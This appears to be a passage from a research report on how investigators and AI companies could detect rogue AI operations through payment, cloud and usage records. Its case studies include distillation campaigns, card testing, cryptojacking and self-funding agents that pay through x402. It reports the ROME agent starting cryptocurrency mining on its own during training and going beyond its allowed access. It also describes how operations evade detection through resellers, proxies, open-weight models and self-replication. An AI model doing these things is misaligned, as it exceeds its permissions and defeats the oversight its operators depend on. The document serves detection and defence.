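Combining payment and hosting records from outside MaxiDed might, in theory, have identified its merchants sooner. MaxiDed paid them only through wallets at two online payment companies, WebMoney and ePayments. Those companies could have listed the wallets that MaxiDed paid, and hosting companies could have checked what the wallets' owners were renting. Half of the abuse-friendly servers sold were at just 15 of the 394 hosting companies, so an investigator would not have needed all of them. But this would have worked only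 if the merchants had given the hosting companies details that matched their wallets, and only after somebody had decided to investigate MaxiDed.

The police made one small join of this kind to check that the seized database was genuine. They subpoenaed ten days of WebMoney's records for a single wallet, which matched 17 of the 31 WebMoney payments in the database for those days. Some of the other 14 may have gone through different wallets, so one request to one payment company can miss much of a business's money.

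MaxiDed's payments also show a limit to the spam study's findings. MaxiDed had depended heavily on WebMoney, which brought in $1.49 million of its $3.4 million revenue. By the time of the raid, Bitcoin had brought in $1.32 million and the gap was narrowing, and the operators had recently added eight other cryptocurrencies. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that cutting off payments would have been viable earlier but was no longer straightforward. They cite a study of a service that sold attacks on websites, which lost its regulated payment channel and made less profit, but survived by switching to cryptocurrency. Spammers were more vulnerable to losing payment channels because they sold to ordinary people who wanted to pay by card.

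### Matching an advertisement to a payment

Cryptocurrency also makes some joins easier, because the payments are public. Backpage was an American classified-advertising site where both independent sex workers and traffickers bought advertisements. From 2015, card companies such as Visa refused to serve it (Fortune, 2017), which left Bitcoin as a way to pay. In *Backpage and Bitcoin*, Portnoff, Huang and colleagues (2017) used those payments to group advertisements by owner. They looked for owners who advertised many different women across several states at a high rate, which they considered a strong indicator of trafficking.

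The matching had four steps:

1. Reconstruct what each advertisement cost and note when it appeared.
2. Search Bitcoin's "mempool", the public queue in which payments wait for confirmation, for a payment of that amount at that time.
3. Trace the payment to the Bitcoin wallet that sent it.
4. Group the advertisements paid for from the same wallet, and compare or combine these groups with those based on phone numbers, email addresses and writing style.

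According to NYU's *Follow the Bitcoin to Find Victims of Human Trafficking*, Backpage published an advertisement as soon as it received the payment. The second step worked because the two timestamps therefore nearly coincided. Suppose, for illustration, that three payments a second enter the queue and one in a thousand happens to be for the right amount. A ten-second window would contain 30 payments, with only about a 3% chance that a stranger's payment also fits. If the website took up to an hour to publish, about 11 strangers' payments would fit. The fourth step works only if an owner keeps using the same wallet.

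The study's best-known error rates are for a classifier that compared writing style. It recognised 90% of pairs of advertisements by the same author and wrongly linked 1% of pairs by different authors. These rates don't measure how accurately the study matched advertisements to Bitcoin payments. To test that, the team bought its own advertisements, so it knew which payments were the right ones. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Automated Tools to Uncover Advertising by Human Traffickers* (2017) reports a high rate of success on these but gives no figure. The results were weaker on real advertisements. Science & Enterprise's *Tracking Algorithms Devised to ID Human Traffickers* (2017) reports that the team could narrow the search but could not consistently tie individual buyers to individual transactions.

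*When the cookie meets the blockchain* (2017) studied a similar problem, linking online purchases to Bitcoin transactions. Under assumptions it describes as realistic, it found a unique match in over 60% of cases and five or fewer candidates in the vast majority. These results can't be used as Backpage's error rate, but they suggest that price and time often narrow the search to a few payments without establishing which is the right one.

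The team collected about 10,000 advertisements over four weeks, enough to form 50 million pairs. If nearly all of these pairs have different authors, the classifier's 1% error rate would still produce about 500,000 false links. This is presumably one reason to use payments as well, since two advertisements that share both a style and a wallet are much less likely to match by coincidence.

Another problem is that the researchers labelled the test advertisements by phone numbers and email addresses, which *Backpage and Bitcoin* itself calls unreliable because criminal organisations change phones so often. If a trafficker used two phones, the labels could show two people, and a classifier that correctly linked that trafficker's advertisements would be marked wrong. Researchers haven't found a good way around this. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026), which studies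 authorship using 513,705 old Backpage advertisements, also takes its labels from phone numbers.

Of the three joins, this one came closest to finding unknown operations. It used only public data to sort a large number of advertisements into groups with a probable common owner. Anyone repeating it would have to record the payment queue in real time, because the final ledger doesn't preserve when each payment first appeared. The study did not identify the wallets' owners or establish that any group was a trafficking ring, which UC San Diego leaves to the police.

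The conditions that made the match possible ended when Backpage closed and the advertisements spread over several competing sites hosted outside the United States. Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, link advertisements across these sites by text, contact details and images, without using payment data. Their software connects any two advertisements that share one of these, then treats each connected group as one person or organisation. Chains of these links can wrongly merge advertisements. If A shares a stock phrase with B, and B has copied a photograph from C, all three are attributed to one poster. In practice, a large part of the data ends up in a single group.

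To deal with this, Freeman and colleagues train a language model to predict whether two advertisements come from the same user, then remove the links in the giant group where it predicts different users. Police and charities have used the results to identify more than 60 potential victims. Freeman and colleagues call them "potential" because convictions usually need a victim's testimony, which is hard to get. This join produced practical results without payment data, but it linked only one kind of record, advertisements from different websites, and could use phone numbers and photographs.

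Chaining would also be a danger for purchase records. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same virtual private network, accountant or default server settings, and a rule that links accounts through any shared detail would group them together. Bitcoin wallets have also become harder to group. *Tumbling Down the Stairs* (2025) describes services that try to make the usual grouping methods unreliable, although it also shows that these disguises can leave traces.

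### Chokepoints and operations

The spam study found a chokepoint, a supplier that many operations depend on and can't easily replace. Finding a chokepoint is different from finding an operation. A card issuer could have hurt most of the spam trade by refusing payments to the three banks, without identifying any spammers.

This works when the issuer can block the bad payments and leave most of the good ones alone. Levchenko and colleagues found that 85% of their pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for the seller's line of business, perhaps because Visa fines banks heavily for disguising risky sellers. An issuer could therefore refuse pharmacy payments to a particular bank in Azerbaijan and allow hotel payments to the same bank. A rogue AI operation might depend just as heavily on a few cloud providers or AI companies, but its payments would carry the same code as other customers'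 payments. No issuer is going to cut off a large cloud provider to stop one customer, so the investigator has to find that customer's account.

A rogue AI operation would be harder to find than the businesses in these studies, because all three had to advertise. Spammers sent their web addresses to millions of strangers, including the researchers. MaxiDed had a public web shop, and anyone could read the Backpage advertisements. In each case this public material provided the first signal, and the payment records came afterwards. A rogue AI operation may only need to buy. If it sells nothing, investigators have no shop where they can make a test purchase and no merchant's bank to identify.

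The evidence on detecting operations through their purchases is discouraging. Domains and servers were the cheap, replaceable parts of the spam business. The merchants on MaxiDed, a server marketplace, are probably the closest counterparts to a rogue AI operation. They rented ordinary servers from hundreds of companies, and outsiders learned of them only because they resold the servers on MaxiDed and the police seized its records. An operation that rents servers for its own use has no reason to leave such a record.

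An operation that earns money by selling services would be easier to investigate. Someone could hire it, pay by card and see which bank received the money, much as the spam researchers did. But they would first need a reason to suspect that seller rather than the legitimate freelancers and small software companies offering the same work.

The Backpage method matched payments to what advertisers bought, so it can be used on a target that sells nothing. It needs a purchase that becomes public almost as soon as it is paid for. A domain registration comes close, because its date is public and registrars publish their prices. If the buyer paid in cryptocurrency, an investigator could search the ledger for a payment of that amount at that time. But a large registrar may sell many domains at the same price within a minute, and stablecoins make false matches even more likely because the same dollar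 price always converts to the same number of tokens. The method can't match a rented GPU server, because no public record shows when the server was switched on.

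## AI companies that traced covert customers by payment and network data

An AI company can join payment and usage records without asking anyone else for data. For each account, it has a name, a payment method, a network address and every request the customer sends. These records share an account number, so the company doesn't need the statistical matching that a bank and a cloud provider would need to join theirs. But it may not know which accounts belong together, because one customer can open thousands of them under false names.

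### The 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of covertly using its Claude models to copy its technology. They allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used "proxy services" that resell access to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer.

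That is about 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could easily reach. The individual requests also looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It looked suspicious only when hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic doesn't say which record first made it suspect the accounts, but it describes the volume, structure and focus of the prompts as unlike normal use.

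| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic mentions shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, which accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. The DeepSeek accounts also sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load so that no single account attracted attention. The shared payment methods helped show that the accounts belonged together. Seferis and Fist's method for finding split training runs starts from a known customer, so it assumes that the customer's accounts have already been linked.

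Anthropic used other evidence to identify the customers: network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request). In DeepSeek's case, the metadata led to specific researchers at the company. A rogue AI operation has no employees who could be traced this way, but a provider could still group its accounts if it had several.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A shift like this can help connect accounts, but only alongside other evidence, because honest customers also switch to new models when they come out.

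Anthropic also had help from "industry partners", which in some cases had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It doesn't name the partners or describe the records they compared. Anthropic had reason to need their help because the resellers spread their traffic over its own API and over cloud platforms that also offer Claude, where the cloud provider normally handles the billing. Anthropic has since shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing with authorities raises legal questions that don't arise when a company combines its own records internally.

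Nearly all the public evidence for these findings comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic gives no error rate and doesn't say how many honest customers its methods flagged. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. This supports the general charge against DeepSeek but not Anthropic's figures for how many accounts were involved.

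### How the customers adapted

By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

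Dividing the traffic by the number of accounts shows how little some of these accounts needed to do:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 860 |

The averages assume that every account was active throughout, so the figures for active accounts may be higher. Even so, a limit on each account's usage would probably have missed most of Moonshot's and Xiaomi's accounts, so someone had to group the accounts to detect them.

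The customers had also made their accounts harder to group. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual cards (card numbers that an issuer creates on request) and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Two accounts run by the same customer therefore didn't need to share an email address, card or network address. Anthropic found the pool anyway but doesn't explain how. When it banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

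Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers served several companies. A card or network address that connects such accounts may therefore identify the reseller rather than the customer. In February Anthropic had described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. If a rogue AI operation bought access this way, it would pay the reseller, and Anthropic's billing records would show only the reseller's cards.

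The September report describes an account that was created with a random email address and used shortly afterward to draft a virology grant application. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic could identify the reseller from the login records, but couldn't tell from those records alone which customer had written the application.

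Checking a reseller's identity doesn't necessarily reveal who controls it. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. One clue Anthropic gives is that the service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Both measures should make replacement accounts more expensive, but they would do less against an operation that needs only one account. The companies in these cases needed thousands of accounts because they wanted millions of answers, whereas the very active agent in Bollinger and colleagues' estimate spends about $75 a day.

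A company that joins its own payment and network records also sees only the part of an operation that uses its services. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles in conversations with at least 25,000 people. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. The studio used other companies' models to create profile pictures and suggest replies for its human workers. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies but had no access to their records.

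### A stolen card and a spy campaign

In *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack*, Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats and payment fraud, connects a stolen payment card to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful.

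Before thieves use or sell a stolen card, they often test it with a tiny or zero-value charge at a real merchant, to see whether the card's bank approves it. Recorded Future tracks the merchants that testing services abuse for this purpose. It followed one card for less than a month:

| Date in 2025 | What Recorded Future observed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | A charge at a merchant known for card tests | Thieves were checking a newly stolen card |
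| 10 October | A second test at the same merchant | They were checking that it still worked before offering it for sale |
| 21 October | Two more tests | The card had changed hands on a criminal marketplace |
| 22 October | An attempted payment of about $200 to Anthropic, which blocked it | The buyer wanted access to Claude under a false identity |

The first four charges are good evidence that somebody had stolen the card. The evidence linking the theft to the spies is much weaker. Recorded Future acknowledges that it "cannot definitively link" the two, but argues that the timing and infrastructure strongly suggest a connection to broader threat operations. The infrastructure is a card-testing service with a Chinese interface that advertises in Chinese-language Telegram groups. Many ordinary fraudsters presumably use it too. Recorded Future doesn't identify any network address, account or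 device that the card's user shared with the espionage group.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September and says the company banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. So the bans were probably finished before the first card test, and about four weeks before the attempted payment. The group may have been trying to regain access, but the card could not have given early warning of the attack. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* nevertheless presents the two events together as an example of how criminals and spies can use fraud to pay for their activities, and leaves out the article's caveat about the missing link.

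Recorded Future has a commercial interest in making the connection. Its article ends by promoting its data on test merchants, and six days after the blocked payment, its owner, Mastercard (2025), announced a product that combines card-network data with Recorded Future's threat intelligence. This interest is a reason to be careful with the article's headline, but it doesn't make the observed charges less reliable. The product also shows that one corporate group can already combine two of the relevant kinds of records.

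Card testing is also too common to be strong evidence of what a buyer wants. Recorded Future counted at least 27 million card records that criminals checked with the help of Telegram-based services in 2025. If 100 of those cards had gone to covert AI operations, a number invented for illustration, a tested card would have a one in 270,000 chance of belonging to such an operation. Keeping a list of test merchants current also takes constant work, because Recorded Future had not previously identified 94% of the more than 1,350 it found that year.

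An AI company can narrow this down because it sees the purchase. Very few tested cards turn up at an AI company, and those that do are linked to an account. Anthropic could compare the email address, network address and device behind the blocked payment with those of the accounts it banned in September. That would be the most direct test of Recorded Future's theory, but neither company describes such a comparison.

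Anthropic's account of the espionage case doesn't mention payments. The attackers had divided their work into tasks that looked legitimate individually, and had told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic detected them from their sustained pattern of use, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, several per second. Claude was also receiving far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files and not writing explanations for a person.

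Despite its stronger headline, Recorded Future suggests only that merchants compare the cardholder's details with those the customer gave at registration, and treat a mismatch as a reason to act sooner on other suspicious signs. It doesn't recommend refusing every mismatch, since that would inconvenience honest customers. This approach is similar to the weighted score described earlier.

### Whether watching the AI providers is enough

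In both cases, usage records seem to have contributed more than payment records. That fits with Bollinger and colleagues' report that the cybersecurity director prefers to watch traffic to inference providers, which run trained models for customers.

The most capable models need more GPUs than most people can buy, so a small number of companies run them. An agent that relies on such a model has to send the provider a request for every step of its reasoning, even if it uses a false name and a stolen card. Newer models also use more computing power for each answer. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference will make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

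Bollinger and colleagues hope that people outside the AI companies could watch this traffic. An observer on the right network can see whether and when a machine contacts a provider's known address, but encryption hides the request itself. Only unusual volume or timing would stand out from legitimate traffic, and accounts that average six requests a day would show neither.

Resellers also hide customers from outside observers. A customer's machine connects to the reseller's address, and the reseller contacts the AI company, so checking the machine's traffic against a list of AI providers' addresses won't reveal the customer. Observers can also be wrong about which model a customer is using. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, while those customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. The AI company has an advantage over outside observers because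 it can read the requests and compare accounts, unless the customer has switched off logging.

An AI company also may not need to decide whether a customer is human. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that looking for technical differences between agents and people would be "futile", because the two increasingly use the same devices and interfaces. The engineer would investigate both with the methods that security teams already use against people. Anthropic's grouping of accounts works this way, since a shared card or proxy is evidence that accounts are connected, whether a person or an agent opened them.

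None of this helps if the operation runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. No AI company then receives its requests. Bollinger and colleagues put the externally visible traces of such a setup at close to zero. The director's argument therefore depends on open-weight models being too weak to matter, and by late 2026 the best of them were only months behind:

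- In overall ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average gap to the best closed models at four months in May 2026.
- In cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. That model also turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.
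- AISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber tests. Its internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown gaps of six to ten months.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

In AISI's longer cyber exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, two months after it detected the espionage campaign. A group planning a similar campaign today could probably use a downloaded model, and no AI company could detect the group from its usage.

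Such a group would still need hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, runs on a modern rack of AI GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. An operation that rents a rack has a cloud account and a monthly bill, so payment and cloud records become more important as API records disappear. The group could also buy access from another company that hosts the model, which open weights allow (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). That host would have billing and usage records like Anthropic's, but might not have a team of investigators to examine them.

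Smaller models reduce the need for rented hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. The software engineer had a lower opinion of models on cheap hardware. If Epoch AI's finding still holds, a home computer in late 2026 can run a model about as good as the best of late 2025. The only purchase record might then be a receipt for a graphics card, which would look the same as a gamer's.

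## Cases in which one of the records is missing

A record may be missing because an operation uses computing power it never pays for, runs on machines its developer already has, or buys from a seller that doesn't ask for a name. There is a recent example of each.

### Computing power that nobody paid for

Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks, a cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing power from two well-known cloud providers and didn't pay the bills. He made nearly $1 million by using it to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, gives enough detail to work out what each company could see.

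The providers' own records had already made them suspicious. They saw numerous accounts under various names and companies, heavy use of processors and storage, and growing debts, and they asked Parks about the odd usage and the unpaid balances. He told one provider that he was building an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but no such company existed. Parks also persuaded the providers to give him higher levels of service and, according to the same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), to let him defer his bills.

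The financial companies saw Parks's income and spending but no large cloud bill, because he wasn't paying one. He moved the coins through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment company and ordinary bank accounts. Prosecutors said he arranged some transfers to avoid the reports that US law requires for certain transactions. His banks could see him receive dollars and spend them on a Mercedes, jewellery and first-class hotels. In the weighted score described earlier, a bank that reported nothing unusual about his cloud payments would have lowered his score by a bit.

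Combining records early would probably have helped, and the easiest way to do it didn't require a bank. Parks registered accounts with email addresses at the domains of two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. If the same domains appeared at both providers, comparing their lists of overdue customers would have shown that one person was running up debts at both.

Combining cloud and bank records would have tested Parks's story. A company with 10,000 students should receive fees and pay teachers, but his money came from selling cryptocurrency. Neither the bank nor the cloud provider could have seen this contradiction from its own records. The evidence would have taken time to appear, because he had to mine the coins before he could sell them. Parks later boasted in a video that he had bought a Mercedes by April, which suggests that the sales would have been visible by then.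 If he used computing power at an even rate, the providers were losing about $440,000 a month, and combining the records at the end of April would have prevented half the loss. A strict credit limit would have stopped him sooner.

The usage records may have been enough anyway. Parks mined less than $1 million in coins with computing power worth more than $3.5 million, so a customer who paid for it would have lost over 70 cents of every dollar spent. Hardly anyone who intended to pay would have mined at that loss. A provider that recognised the mining and saw the overdue bill had strong evidence of fraud, even without the customer's bank records.

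Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors described his use of cloud accounts, exchanges and banks, so investigators did eventually combine the records, but too late to limit the loss. They also had a suspect with a home and bank accounts, whereas a rogue AI operation that ran up the same debts might leave them nobody to arrest.

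### Mining on the developer's own servers

A team at Alibaba trained ROME, an AI agent, to do programming and other practical computer tasks. During training, ROME began mining cryptocurrency on the training servers without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, explains how the team found out.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. The alerts included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, the team compared the times of the alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that the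 agent had started these actions itself. It had diverted GPUs from training to mining and opened the kind of connection to an outside address that can weaken a firewall's protection.

The team matched firewall alerts to training logs by time. The alerts came first but didn't show whether an intruder or the agent had caused them, so the team used the logs to determine which it was. Both sets of records came from systems the team already used, so it didn't have to ask another company for customer data.

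Purchase records would have been useless here because Alibaba had already provided the GPUs. The mining raised the cost of training but created no new customer, invoice or card payment. Any mined coins would have gone to a wallet, which might have given investigators a financial trail, but the team mentions neither a wallet nor an amount in its account.

ROME only partly fits the definition of a rogue AI operation. It took computing power that its task didn't need, but the technical report doesn't describe it using the proceeds to keep itself running. The report treats the mining as a side effect of training. The case suggests that cloud providers should look for mining, since the same check could catch both a fraudster like Parks and an agent like ROME, though it would not catch an agent that earned money by writing software.

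METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start small deployments without human knowledge or permission. These deployments would run on the companies' own machines and require no purchases.

### Agents that pay from their own wallets

An agent that leaves its developer's machines has to find others, and it may be able to pay for them without identifying itself. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a program that controls a wallet on a public blockchain can transact without the account and identity checks that ordinary finance requires.

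In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen launched Automaton, free software for running an agent that is meant to earn the money it runs on. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own description, says the agent creates a wallet when it first starts. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and at zero it stops. An agent that does well can start a copy of itself and fund the copy's wallet. The agents run on Conway Cloud, which accepts stablecoins for servers, domain names and the use of models such as Claude and GPT. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reports that Conway Cloud requires no account or identity check, but that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at any meaningful scale.

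A rogue agent that bought the same things from the same sellers as an Automaton agent would leave much the same records. Automaton itself isn't meant to be rogue. Its rules forbid fraud and break-ins, and the person who launches an agent has the right to inspect every change it makes to itself.

Conway uses x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that sites have rarely used. Descriptions by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and shop, and by Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, together give the steps of a typical payment:

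1. The agent asks a seller's server for something, such as an answer from an AI model.
2. The server replies with the 402 code and payment instructions that software can read.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount with its wallet's secret key and repeats the request.
4. A "facilitator", a service that processes these payments, submits the authorisation to the blockchain, which moves the stablecoins from the agent's address to the seller's.
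5. The seller delivers what the agent asked for.

The whole exchange can happen without a person approving it. It also leaves two records, which overlap only in part:

| Detail | Public ledger | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet addresses of buyer and seller | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and time | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent asked for | No | Yes |
| Internet address the request came from | No | Yes, if it keeps logs |
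| Name of the person behind the agent | No | Only if it asks |

A public blockchain's payment records and a seller's records are easier to join than a bank's and a cloud provider's. Both contain the buyer's wallet address, so an investigator doesn't need to match buyers by name and country. Once a seller has identified a suspicious wallet, anyone can look up the other addresses it has paid, and the sellers who own those addresses can say what they supplied. With card payments, only the card's issuer could provide that list. The method works as long as the operation keeps using the same wallet.

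The payment trail may end at a cryptocurrency address with no name attached. But a person who launches an agent usually has to give it some money, so the exchange that sold those first coins may have the buyer's name on record.

An investigator may not need a name to stop the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because whoever administers the agent's server can still shut it down. Conway Cloud also buys from other companies. Wen bought physical servers for it, and somebody presumably pays the AI companies for the models it offers. Those companies would see Conway's account rather than the agent's, much as Anthropic saw resellers' accounts.

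### How many there are, and whether they earn their keep

Jin and colleagues measured x402 payments made in the stablecoin USDC on Base, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, over 30 days ending in early August 2026. They counted 11.64 million payments from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, totaling $639,049, an average of five and a half cents each. Cards are impractical for such small sums because a standard online card fee in the United States includes a fixed 30 cents, so banks are unlikely to see these purchases individually.

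The average buyer in this market spent about $38 in the 30 days. The very active API agent described earlier would spend $2,250 a month, about 60 times as much. All the buyers together spent only enough for about 280 such agents, or for between 31 and 40 servers with eight H100s each. For now, a $2,250 monthly bill might stand out on this ledger, although a few buyers could be spending far more than the average. It will stand out less if ordinary businesses start paying this way.

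The count may be too high because each "buyer" is a wallet address, so one agent may appear as several buyers, and some buyers may be simple scripts with no AI. It may also be too low because Jin and colleagues left out ordinary stablecoin transfers and other networks. Mao and colleagues considered a rival protocol from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo more mature than x402 in early 2026.

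Public registers of agents give larger counts, but these are less informative. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 agent identities registered on 26 blockchain networks. The network with 62% of the identities had only 2% of the feedback that agents and users leave after dealing with each other, which suggests that many registered agents do very little. A rogue agent would also have no reason to register. Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that advertise tools for other software to use. About a quarter of the wallets had sent no successful transaction in 2026. The researchers couldn't classify 52% of the transactions from the other wallets, even though the ledger is public and they already knew the wallets were linked to agents.

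It is even harder to tell from a ledger whether an agent or a person is in charge. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI agents that supposedly invest in cryptocurrency, found that most didn't trade by themselves. Developers said the vast majority were basic connections to other services, even on platforms with more than 17,000 agent launches. The study acknowledges that its public data makes it difficult to separate autonomous from human-supervised trading.

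There is little evidence that any agent supports itself for long. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out the condition it would have to meet:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The right side is its total spending over the same period on running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts that have to be repeated.

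Two figures in the paper suggest the gap isn't enormous. One agent reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left for everything else. But these figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

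In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said thousands of Automaton agents were already running, but he was vague about which of them made money. He also said the agents used up their server credits within minutes each time he added $1,000, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up. So a person was paying at least part of the agents' costs at that point, and his card companies had a record of it.

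*Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes a more controlled test in which Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

Newer models are much better at freelance work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and compares the results with a professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index supplies the projects, so it doesn't test whether an agent could find clients and collect payment, but earning the cost of a small server looks far more achievable than it did a year earlier.

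Qu and colleagues point out that a family of self-copying agents survives if new copies start faster than anyone shuts the old ones down. If combining the records takes weeks of requests to different companies, investigators could correctly identify every server on their list and still fail to stop the agent, because it had moved to other servers.

### Whether purchases are the easy part to stop

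Identity checks can hinder a rogue AI only where the seller performs them. In 2025, they were still an obstacle for agents in RepliBench, AISI's set of self-replication tests. METR found that by early 2026, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, skills that are probably closer to those needed to deceive a compliance department.

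Segerie (2024) wrote in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the threat of self-replicating AI received too little discussion. One sceptic replied in the comments that such agents would live at the fringes of society, always fighting off attempts to shut them down. The sceptic thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power, and that agents would be easier to detect the more work they did.

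Another commenter doubted that anyone could lock down legitimate computing so easily, because that would require controlling who buys or rents ordinary eight-GPU servers. A third pointed to the many untracked GPUs around the world and expected some countries to keep lax rules even if others tightened theirs. One participant had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check.

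The two sides were closer than they sounded. The third commenter thought that governments could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs, and argued only that shutting down every operation would be difficult. The sceptic mainly argued that small operations couldn't keep up with AI companies that had vastly more computing power. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a small operation that survives is dangerous. The second commenter worried that rogue agents could catch up if the companies agreed to slow down.

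Another objection in the same discussion was that rogue agents would have to compete with companies that use AI agents to sell the same services. Competition should push prices down towards the cost of the computing power, leaving a rogue agent little or no profit to fund its operation. This argument is weaker for an agent that steals its computing power, as Parks did, or makes its money from crime.

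Purchases for a large model would be easier to stop than purchases for a small one. The commenters imagined a frontier model that might need eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each, which would cost $128,000 to $247,000 a month at the October 2026 prices given earlier. An operation that paid such a bill through x402 on Base would account for a fifth to nearly two-fifths of the spending that Jin and colleagues measured, and would be very hard to miss. But the small model that crossed three continents needs only one H100, at $2,000 to $2,600 a month. To stop an agent from renting one, governments would have to police rentals that are routine for small companies and researchers.

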